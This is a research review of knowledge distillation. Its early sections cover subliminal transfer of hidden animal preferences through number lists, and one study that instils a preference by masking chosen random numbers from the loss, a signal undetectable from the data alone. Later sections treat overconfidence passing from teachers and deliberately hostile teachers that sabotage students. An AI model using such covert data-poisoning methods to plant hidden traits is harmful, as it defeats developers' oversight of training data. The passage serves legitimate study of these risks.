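The account also suggests why the teacher and student usually need the same base model, because the accidental link between a vector and certain numbers differs between models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher raised cat preference in a student of the same model from 2.0% to 67.7%, but had almost no positive effect on students of four other Qwen2.5 sizes. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of the preference did pass between model families. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a cat preference, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same data did so in 57 to 80% of their answers.

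### Whether the two accounts conflict

The artefact claim is about when a preference transfers, and the steering account is about what the student learns when it does. Most findings from the two accounts are compatible. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the adapter's weights recovered most of the effect. They also copied activations from a student into the untrained model, and the preference appeared at many different insertion positions in the prompt. A steering vector would behave this way. The adapter may produce the vector at the word "Qwen", and later positions may then use it. Measuring $v_{\text{student}}$ under a mismatched prompt would be a good test of this explanation, which predicts that the vector should shrink.

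Both groups used adapters for their main results, and both found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning on ordinary number lists. But when the steering researchers fully fine-tuned students of steered teachers, the students learned the vectors, with similarities above 0.3 for every trait. Their behaviour shifted too, though less than with adapters. The steered teachers had written 100,000 lists, ten times as many as the prompted ones, which may have helped. Feng and colleagues needed only 10,000 lists from steered teachers to pass on preferences for owls, cats and dogs under full fine-tuning. Students can therefore learn a steering vector without adapters, although adapters make it easier.

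The two groups do disagree on whether plain gradient descent can pass on the preference. Nearly all these experiments use Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The steering researchers found that plain gradient descent failed, while Nief and colleagues found that it worked about as well. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it worked with 100,000 different lists and a very high learning rate, but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, so different training settings may explain the disagreement.

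*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the steering account. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on lists from two kinds of teacher, one steered with an animal vector and the other prompted to love the animal. Students of steered teachers clearly reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when they preferred the animal just as strongly.

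Part of this difference may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to describe each animal, while the steering researchers used the teacher's prompt. A prompted student could have learned the prompt's vector without matching the animal's. But Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student and trained only one vector at one layer, which worked very well on lists from steered teachers but failed on lists from prompted ones. The steering researchers' tests on Qwen students were less strict because they applied the vector at every layer. A prompt changes activations throughout the model, and a single vector at one layer may capture too little of that change in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the models Hadley and Gultepe used.

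Steering doesn't explain the digit experiment either. The closest equivalent to steering in that small network is training only the constants added at each layer, with the weight matrices frozen. When the steering researchers did this, the students' accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing.

### Random numbers with no teacher

If a student learns from accidental links between numbers and animals, an experimenter should be able to exploit those links without a teacher. Long and Paulo did this in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026). They took about 20,000 prompts asking for more numbers and filled in the replies with random numbers from 0 to 999, each equally likely.

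They first trained an adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on all the numbers. They used this student's gradients to estimate how much training on each number would push the student towards naming elephants rather than 16 other animals. They then trained a new student from the original model on the same lists, but computed the loss without the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. Those numbers stayed in the student's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

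| Numbers left out of the loss | Share of answers naming elephants |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17% |
| Random choice | 18–21% |
| The 27% most against elephants | 80% |
| The 27% most in favour of elephants | Near zero |

The figures are averages over five training seeds. The same procedure raised the figure for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but animals the model rarely names, such as snakes and dragons, reached only 6 to 8%.

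The effect was spread across many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by their estimated push towards elephants and left out one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they left out the most favourable tenth to 50% when they left out the least favourable. This fits the idea that many numbers each contribute a little better than the idea that only a few divergent tokens matter, though the effect may be more concentrated in data from a real teacher.

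The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of one model with different seeds or data orders. Masking also worked much less well when Long and Paulo took the estimates from the untrained model, raising the elephant rate to only about 25 to 28%. A number's effect therefore depends on the student's weights at that point in training, so anyone inspecting the lists alone would be unlikely to find the signal.

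The selection supplied the information that a teacher would otherwise provide. Long and Paulo knew which animal they wanted the student to prefer and used the student's gradients to choose the numbers. The experiment shows that someone who controls only which tokens count towards the loss could give a model a preference, even if every number came from a fair random generator. Random choices had no effect, so it doesn't show that ordinary random data instils preferences by accident. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and are unsure why the method works. All their students used adapters, so it is still unclear whether it works under full fine-tuning.

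## Students of overconfident teachers

A teacher's confidence is much easier to see than its love of owls, which passes to the student through almost invisible differences in number lists. Distillation on probabilities trains the student to reproduce that confidence directly, and distillation on text trains it to write any confidence figure the teacher writes. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have the same calibration, but real students match only roughly. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that the usual distillation loss transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

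### Learning from a probe instead of the teacher's answers

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested a badly overconfident teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer choices. The students were classifiers about 80 times smaller. One learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to the five answers, and another learned from a probe, a small network that reads a model's hidden states (the internal activations from which it computes its output).

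To build the probe, the researchers recorded the teacher's activations at the last token of each question, in all 28 layers. This gives about 100,000 numbers per question. They trained a two-layer network to predict the correct answer from these numbers, then used the network's probabilities as the student's training target.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
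| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 2 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 |

The probe reads the same model, so it is fairly close to a neutral teacher. The ordinary student took on about 15 of a possible 24 points of overconfidence, or 65%, measured against the probe's student. But the probe was also more accurate than the teacher, which may explain some of the difference.

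Brown and Russell argue that the hidden states contain information about the answer that the output layer distorts. That layer has to predict the next token of any text, so the probability of "B" depends partly on things like the prompt's format. A simpler explanation is that the probe, unlike the teacher, was trained on correct answers to this kind of problem with a loss that penalises confident mistakes. Rescaling the teacher's probabilities might have removed much of the overconfidence without a probe. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) recommends doing this with a temperature setting that smooths the teacher's outputs, but Brown and Russell didn't include it in their comparison.

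Mean confidence is a coarse measure of calibration, since opposite errors cancel. A student that assigned 20% to each of the five answers would also have no gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and the probe's student is not far above that level. A student trained only on the correct answers was just as accurate (29.3%), but the calibration comparison doesn't include it, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed to its student's calibration.

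Confidence on wrong answers is more informative. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in small text classifiers in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*. They tuned the teacher to stay uncertain on hard examples, and where its top answer was still wrong, they moved some of that answer's probability to the correct one. On a test that sorts banking questions into 77 types, the resulting student had an ECE of 0.28 on its wrong answers, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for students trained by three other distillation methods. Because accuracy on wrong answers is zero, these figures are the students' average confidence when they were wrong. The new student was also better than an ordinary distilled student at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones, so it had not just become less confident about everything. The benefit mostly disappeared when there were only four classes to choose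 from.

Some methods try to protect the student by checking the teacher's uncertainty. The method in *Distilling What Matters* (2026) suppresses training updates when the teacher is less certain than the student. This should help when the teacher is visibly unsure, but it would probably let through most of the AQuA-RAT teacher's mistakes, because that teacher was usually confident.

### Changing only the stated confidence

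Teachers can also pass on confidence by stating it as a number in their text. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this route by training students on similar answers with different confidence figures.

They had the reasoning model Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions 20 times each and state its confidence from 1 to 100. They then replaced that number at the end of the response and wherever it appeared in the reasoning trace. Another model checked that the wording still fitted the new number, so that a trace saying "definitely true" would not end with a confidence of 35. The students started from the base version of the same model and trained on 10,000 of these traces.

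The researchers compared several sources for the new figure. One was a linear probe trained to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, whether that answer would be right. Another was the share of the 20 answers to the question that were correct, and a third was how often the model gave that particular answer. The table shows the ECE on new questions from the same trivia collection and the average ECE over three other sets of factual questions.

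| Confidence figure in the training text | ECE, same collection | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Frequency of the answer | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe's score for the answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

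All five students had about the same accuracy (75% on the trivia collection and 28% on the other sets), so the differences in ECE come from confidence. The training sets may not have contained exactly the same traces, because the wording check depended on the new figure, but the teachers were still matched much more closely than in most distillation experiments.

The students reproduced specific errors in their labels. In the quarter of cases where the original model's confidence most exceeded the probe's, the student trained on the model's own figures differed from the probe by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.16 for the student trained on the probe's scores. On the 13% of questions where the probe's score was far higher than the answer's frequency, the frequency underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the student trained on frequencies was underconfident too.

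But copying doesn't explain every result. The share of correct answers was a more accurate label than the probe's score, yet it produced a worse student. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made two hybrid sets of labels. When they kept the order of the accuracy labels but used the probe's values, the ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.233. When they kept the probe's order but used the accuracy values, it fell to 0.145. They suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because it reflects what the model represents internally about a question. Some of the variation in measured accuracy has no such basis, in their view, so the student can only memorise it for each training question, which doesn't help with new ones.

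The probe fails to detect some misconceptions, and so does its student, because training on the probe's scores can't correct what the probe misses. In a multiple-choice version, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

### Failures under a hostile teacher

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing et al., ACL 2026) describes several ways distillation goes wrong, some of which affect ordinary teachers. For example, when a student has to match the teacher's whole distribution, much of the loss comes from tiny probabilities of common words such as "the" in places where they are irrelevant.

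An ordinary teacher may also score a student's wrong answers above its correct ones. The researchers had students write 16 completions per prompt and scored them with an on-policy distillation loss. With a Qwen3-8B teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the wrong completion had a lower loss than the correct one in 36% of comparisons on a mathematics test and 60% on a hard knowledge test. Training on these scores would push the student towards many of its own mistakes. A teacher four times as large did no better on the knowledge test, where the figure was 66%. However, the loss is a sum over tokens, so differences in length might explain some of these results.

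The worst failures came from teachers that Zhan and colleagues had deliberately made hard to learn from. They rewarded a teacher both for correct answers and for text to which a smaller model would assign low probability. The Qwen teacher remained about as accurate as before, but its student's score on the mathematics test fell from 52.6% to 21.5%. The researchers then examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards.

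Many of the new answers were fluent and assertive but false, especially on factual questions. In other cases, the student reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time. Some students got stuck repeating short phrases.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the teachers to guess, since a lucky guess earns as much reward as a known answer, and that distillation passed this overconfidence to the students. They didn't test this by measuring the students' confidence. Their main evidence was that a student often found the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts but not in most of them. This suggests that the student's answers are worded assertively but vary from one attempt to the next. General damage to the student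 could also cause that inconsistency.

### Reasoning students and their instruct siblings

Two groups measured the calibration of ordinary reasoning students, including DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student. The most closely related model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked the models to answer and give a confidence from 0 to 100%. The table shows accuracy followed by ECE.

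| Test | Instruct model | R1's student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 68.0%, 0.136 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 68.7%, 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 29.7%, 0.324 |
| FreshQA (changing facts) | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 53.5%, 0.299 |

The student was better calibrated than the instruct model in mathematics and science, but worse on factual questions. Its calibration in mathematics seems to have improved because its accuracy rose much more than its confidence. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their mean confidence on AIME, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, would be about 85% for the instruct model and 90% for the student.

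On factual questions, distillation added little knowledge, and the student declined to answer far less often than the instruct model (76 questions compared with 2,492 across the two factual tests). ECE covers only the questions a model attempted, so the student's figures include many that the instruct model declined. But on the questions both attempted, the two were equally accurate and the student was still slightly worse calibrated (ECE of 0.640 compared with 0.591). The lack of refusals isn't caused by starting from a base model, because two other reasoning students that started from instruct models also rarely declined.

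In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about reasoning tasks but the opposite one about factual questions. On the trivia test TriviaQA, R1's student had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the instruct model, at almost the same accuracy. The student was also better calibrated on a second set of factual questions. Across six reasoning models and six datasets, the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Removing the exploration of alternatives from the traces made calibration worse, so part of the style that students copy from R1 seems to help them judge their own answers.

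The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, because Yoon and colleagues made the models reason about their confidence before stating it, which R1's student rarely did unprompted. But when Zeng and colleagues asked the models to assess their confidence in a separate step, the student was still worse on SimpleQA. The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Yoon and colleagues found that the student rarely gave a confidence below 55%. This does little harm on TriviaQA, where the student was right 73% of the time. On a test where it is right 7% of the time, such high confidence would produce an ECE of nearly 0.5 or more.

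Neither study included a student of a neutral teacher, so they can't show how much of the students' overconfidence came from R1. But Zeng and colleagues found that R1 was better calibrated than its student on every test, so the student's overconfidence wasn't simply a copy of R1's. The same calculation as before gives a mean confidence on SimpleQA of about 62% for R1 and 78% for the student, even though the student answered far fewer questions correctly.

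### Confidence that is right for the teacher and wrong for the student

A perfectly calibrated teacher can still mislead a weaker student, because its confidence describes its own chance of success. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define this problem for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose a developer has a function $\hat R$ that looks at the history $h$ of a task so far and estimates the probability that the agent will complete it. The function is calibrated on the teacher. The calibration-transfer gap is its largest error when the student does the work:

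$$\Delta = \sup_c \big|\, \Pr(\text{student succeeds} \mid \hat R(h) = c) - c \,\big|.$$

The symbol $\sup_c$ means the largest value over all confidence levels $c$.

For example, a teacher that has found the faulty line in a program might repair it 80% of the time, as the function predicts. A student at the same point might succeed only 50% of the time, which makes the gap at least 0.30. The student's mistakes also lead to situations that were rare or absent when the developer fitted the function. The mismatch is even more direct when the teacher has seen the solution, a case that *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines.

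On-policy distillation might help with these unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't remove the difference in ability between teacher and student. If the teacher scores a step highly because it could finish the task from there, the student may still be unable to finish it.

So far the gap is only a definition supported by a plausible argument. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 core papers and found none that measured whether predictions of success on a whole task stay calibrated when a student carries it out, or that tested whether on-policy distillation shrinks the gap. The R1 results fit the idea, but they concern single answers, and the student stated its own confidence instead of using an estimate fitted to R1. The good results of Xi and colleagues don't test the idea either, because their confidence labels came from a model with the same pretraining as the student and similar accuracy. A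 direct test would apply a teacher's calibrated estimates to the student's attempts at the same tasks, then refit the estimates on some of those attempts and measure how much of the error this removes.

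## Students of teachers that have seen the answer

A developer who has no stronger model to use as a teacher can use the student itself and show it the answer. In this method, called on-policy self-distillation, the model first attempts a question as the student. Then, as the teacher, it sees the same question with a hint, such as a worked solution or feedback on the attempt, and scores each token the student wrote. The model won't have the hint when people use it, so it may learn a level of confidence that only the hint justified. *The Illusion of Certainty*, which researchers at Salesforce published in April 2026, tries to prove that this happens, measures it in two models and proposes a remedy.

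### One model as student and teacher

Three groups introduced the method in January 2026. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's answer to the same question as the hint and tell it to write its own response, a method they call SDFT. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without the expert's answer and 100% with it, so a hint can make the teacher far more capable than the student.

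Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Its hints are error messages or one of the model's own successful attempts. In one example, the student writes a Python function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then lowers the probability of the faulty part of the code, although it hasn't seen a corrected version. In both methods the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, whereas *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) keeps the teacher fixed at the initial model.

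Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the hint, $y$ the student's completion and $p$ the model's probabilities. *The Illusion of Certainty* gives the loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big).$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first. The researchers asked the model to end each completion with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The sum runs over every token, so it splits into two parts:

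$$\sum_t = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reasoning and answer}} + \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{stated confidence}}.$$

The same training that improves the student's answers therefore also pulls its confidence towards whatever the teacher would write after seeing the hint.

In the SDFT experiments, the expert's answer in the hint ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher would probably write 1.0 whatever it had inferred from the hint. Removing that line would show how much of the teacher's confidence comes from seeing a solution and how much from copying the number.

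### Three propositions and their assumptions

The theoretical argument uses two success rates. Let $R$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student answers a question $X$ correctly with probability $\mu(X)$, and the teacher, which also sees a hint $Z$, does so with probability $\mu_T(X,Z)$.

Proposition 1 concerns an information gap. It assumes that the hint says something about whether the answer will be right that the question alone does not. The teacher's success rate then varies with the hint, so nobody can calculate it from the question. The best prediction from the question, measured by squared error, is the average over hints, which the proof equates with the student's own success rate:

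$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X\big] = \mu(X).$$

Proposition 2 is about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. It states a standard result that if the hint $Z$ is informative about the reasoning $A$, the teacher's outputs are on average less spread out than outputs given the question $X$ alone, or $H(A \mid X,Z) < H(A \mid X)$. The researchers then argue that reverse KL makes the student equally concentrated, and that the student expresses this as high confidence. Neither step follows from the inequality. The second can fail because a model could put nearly all its probability on an output that includes "Confidence: 0.3".

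Proposition 3 assumes that developers select helpful hints, meaning that the teacher's average success rate with these hints is at least as high as the student's on every question and higher on some. Averaged over questions, the teacher's success rate is then higher than the student's. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, but the assumption is realistic, as the jump from 42% to 100% in tool choice shows.

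Propositions 1 and 3 can't describe the same training run, because they apply to different ways of choosing hints. Suppose a student is right 40% of the time on some question. A third of the possible hints raise its success rate to 95%, and the rest are misleading and lower it to 12.5%. The average over all hints is 40%, as it must be under Proposition 1. If the developer keeps only the good hints, as in Proposition 3, the average is 95%, which is also the best prediction of the teacher's success from the question alone.

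Each proof is valid under its own assumption. But the researchers use Proposition 1 to argue that an ideal student would report its own success rate and that the distillation loss prevents this. With selected hints, even a student that averaged perfectly over its teacher's hints would report 95%, so selection is enough to cause overconfidence even if the training procedure works correctly. Proposition 1 also requires the model's unhinted answers to match the average of its hinted ones, which isn't guaranteed for language models even when nobody selects the hints.

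### What the loss does with many hints

How closely the student copies its teacher's certainty depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that under forward KL, the best student matches the teacher's distributions averaged over hints. That average is at least as spread out as the individual distributions are, so there is no reason to expect forward KL to make the student more certain than its teacher.

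Under reverse KL, the best student follows the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher writes "1.0" with probability 0.99 after one hint and 0.50 after another, and otherwise writes a lower figure. The ordinary average is 0.745, but the rescaled geometric mean is about 0.91, so the student ends up closer to the more certain version of the teacher. This supports the direction of the researchers' argument. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in practice, and Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric divergence for stability, so the effect may be weaker in other implementations.

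A teacher that has seen the answer could also teach the student caution. The teacher scores the confidence line after reading the student's attempt, and if the attempt is wrong, a teacher that judges well would expect a low figure. The propositions don't cover this effect because they concern the teacher's success at answering, whereas its scoring of the confidence line depends on how it judges the student's answer.

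Whether real teachers can judge attempts seems to depend on the subject. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hinted teacher scores correct attempts higher than incorrect ones. For Qwen3-8B on biology questions, a correct attempt outscored an incorrect one 81 to 92% of the time. For a different model on contest mathematics, the figure was 50.5%, about chance. Measuring the teacher's stated confidence separately after right and wrong attempts would show which way the teacher pushes the student.

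There is better evidence that hints remove expressions of doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had DeepSeek-R1's 7B student solve 100 mathematics problems with and without seeing a full solution. When it saw the solution, its use of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. The responses were also much shorter, but the rate per 1,000 tokens still fell by about two thirds.

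Kim and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, and another on 800 correct responses written without it. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, the original model scored 54.8%. The copy trained on responses written without the solution scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on responses written with it scored 20.2%. The two training sets differed in length as well as in expressions of doubt. They did not measure calibration, but a student whose accuracy falls this far becomes more overconfident unless its confidence also falls.

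### The cost of a borrowed confidence

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between a stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a student is right with probability $p$ and always states confidence $q$, its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

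Suppose a student that is right 40% of the time copies a confidence of 0.95 from its teacher. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.95² = 0.54. If it stated 0.40 instead, the score would be 0.24. The difference, 0.30, is the square of the gap between 0.95 and 0.40. A constant confidence of 0.40 gives the lowest expected score of any constant, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

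A student can score below 0.24 only if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The score therefore measures this ability, which the ECE can fail to detect.

### Confidence rises, but the gap falls

The Salesforce researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-choice task like the one Shenfeld and colleagues used. Each cell of the table gives accuracy and mean confidence in percent, and the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

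| Model and task | Original | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 31.0, 89.7, **58.7** | 49.1, 97.2, **48.1** | 80.6, 93.5, **12.9** |
| Qwen, tools | 64.7, 97.1, **32.4** | 67.6, 99.6, **32.0** | 66.2, 97.3, **31.1** |
| Olmo, science | 33.8, 83.1, **49.3** | 45.2, 88.2, **43.0** | 63.0, 94.9, **31.9** |
| Olmo, tools | 54.4, 91.1, **36.7** | 67.6, 98.1, **30.5** | 68.0, 98.5, **30.5** |

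Mean confidence rose in all eight cases, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence gap fell in all eight. The ECE also fell in all eight. The models were very overconfident before distillation and somewhat less so after it. The researchers' own figures therefore contradict their claim that distillation widens the gap and makes overconfidence worse.

Some of the reductions are too small to mean much. The SDFT accuracies for tools are all multiples of 1/68, so that test probably had 68 questions, each worth about 1.5 points. For Qwen on tools, we can safely conclude only that the gap hardly changed.

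The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning also weakens the case against hinted teachers. The researchers trained the same models with GRPO, which rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. These models had a higher ECE than the SDPO students in three of the four settings. Their high confidence can't have come from a teacher's hints, so some of the SDPO students' confidence probably doesn't either. A neutral teacher for this experiment would see the same solution, but with the student's original confidence in place of 1.0.

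The tests on unfamiliar subjects still support a narrower claim, that distillation raises stated confidence whether or not accuracy keeps up. After SDFT on tools, Olmo's accuracy on science fell slightly to 32.9%, but its confidence rose to 90.3%, widening the gap between them from 49 to 57 points. In the other three pairings of model and unfamiliar subject, the gap widened by less than a point.

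On-policy self-distillation doesn't reliably raise accuracy, even in the subject a model is trained on. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in mathematics and coding it improved models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters only under narrow conditions. In other cases, performance fell or the model's behaviour collapsed.

A student's confidence can also stop distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The measure here is the probability that a correct answer gets strictly more confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting as failures. For Qwen on tools, it fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT because the student gave almost every answer maximum confidence. The measure improved in six of the eight cases, though, so saturation this severe was not typical.

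The same caution applies to what the researchers call a scaling law of miscalibration. They trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with SDFT, and mean confidence stayed near 100% at every size, so the students' confidence didn't track their ability. But if confidence stays near 100% while accuracy grows with size, the overconfidence gap shrinks. The researchers also tested 12 leading models of early 2026. Most were overconfident on the chemistry questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 83.8%. The models' developers don't disclose enough about training to link either result to distillation.

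### Replacing the stated confidence

The remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), keeps the hint but changes the confidence figure. For each training question, the student makes eight attempts without a hint, and a program checks them. If six are right, the target confidence is 0.75. CaOPD replaces the confidence figures in the student's completion and the teacher's hint with this target, then trains with the same loss as before. It measures the success rate again during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

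The change to the hint probably accounts for most of the remedy's effect. When the two models predict the first digit of the confidence, neither has the completion's figure in its context yet, but the teacher has the hint's figure and can copy it. Under SDPO, the attempts already exist, so the remedy adds almost no computation. SDFT needs additional attempts, and with four or fewer the student remained overconfident.

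The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 49.1, 0.486 | 50.0, 0.266 | 80.6, 0.157 | 80.3, 0.141 |
| Qwen, tools | 67.6, 0.321 | 70.6, 0.228 | 66.2, 0.298 | 70.9, 0.133 |
| Olmo, science | 45.2, 0.429 | 44.8, 0.176 | 63.0, 0.286 | 64.0, 0.241 |
| Olmo, tools | 67.6, 0.304 | 72.1, 0.177 | 68.0, 0.314 | 67.6, 0.180 |

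CaOPD lowered the ECE in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the stated confidence can be separated from the rest of what the student learns. It also suggests that the figure in the hint matters a great deal, since the SDFT teachers received the same solutions with and without CaOPD.

The students are still not well calibrated. The paper highlights Qwen's gap of −0.7 points on tools after SDFT with CaOPD, but its ECE was 0.228, so large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On science, the corresponding student was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 38.2% and an accuracy of 50.0%. Its Brier score was 0.281, better than the 0.477 without CaOPD but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The results with SDPO were better, and all four students scored better than they would have by always stating a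 confidence equal to their accuracy.

One possible reason is that the target is the student's success rate on the question, but the student states its confidence after giving a particular answer. If a student solves a question on 40% of its attempts, CaOPD trains it to write 0.40 after right and wrong answers alike. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the success rate is the right target for confidence stated before reasoning, while confidence stated afterwards should be trained on whether that answer is correct. Their method asks for both figures, and its ECE for a 7B model on a mathematics test was roughly half that of the best single-figure method. However, in the trivia experiments by Xi and colleagues, a probe's average score for a question was a slightly better label than its score for the individual answer, so a target for the whole question isn't always worse.

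The main alternative is to put calibration into the reward. In RLCR, the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model gets 1 point for a right answer and loses the squared error of its confidence. On science questions, Qwen trained this way had an ECE of 0.143, almost the same as with SDPO and CaOPD, but its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO and 80.3% for CaOPD. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward with only light tuning of the training, and stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%.

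### When the subject changes

The researchers trained each model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other to see whether students had learned to judge their own ability in general. The last two columns give accuracy, mean confidence and the gap.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tools | Science | 36.7, 96.1, **59.4** | 44.3, 33.4, **−10.9** |
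| Olmo | Tools | Science | 32.9, 90.3, **57.4** | 38.1, 75.2, **37.1** |
| Qwen | Science | Tools | 66.2, 99.1, **32.9** | 64.7, 95.4, **30.7** |
| Olmo | Science | Tools | 50.0, 87.2, **37.2** | 54.4, 86.4, **32.0** |

CaOPD lowered the ECE in all four cases, but students trained on science were still nearly as overconfident about tools with it as without it. The best-looking result is Qwen's on science, where the ECE fell from 0.599 to 0.358. A general fall in confidence explains this better than the researchers' view that the student had learned a general skill of reporting its uncertainty. The student was no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones (0.348 compared with 0.353 without CaOPD), and its Brier score of 0.365 was well above the 0.25 it would have got by always stating its accuracy.

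The correction can also go too far when a model learns two tasks in succession. When Olmo learned science first and tools second with CaOPD, it was right about tools 67.6% of the time but stated a mean confidence of 42.7%. It was underconfident by 25 points, compared with overconfident by 29 without CaOPD, and its Brier score worsened from 0.294 to 0.331. Other results were much better; for example, when Qwen learned tools first and science second, CaOPD reduced its ECE on science from 0.513 to 0.126.

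Low confidence can easily be mistaken for good calibration. The smallest student, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CaOPD, was right about 58% of the time but stated a confidence of about 0.3. The researchers say this faithfully reflects its limits and suggest using such a model to pass difficult questions to a larger one. A student that is underconfident by 28 points would also pass on many questions it could have answered. This costs money but is usually safer than using the SDFT version, which stated a confidence of 1.0.

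Developers may not be able to avoid the problem by choosing different hints. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* that wrong solutions from a larger model helped student models in mathematics almost as much as correct ones. Correct and incorrect hints changed the student in nearly the same way, except at the tokens of the final answer. If the same holds for stated confidence, a wrong solution ending in "Confidence: 1.0" would make a student just as confident as a correct one would, even though a wrong solution doesn't raise the teacher's success rate, as Proposition 3 assumes hints do.

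## Combining adapters: suppressed reasoning text returns

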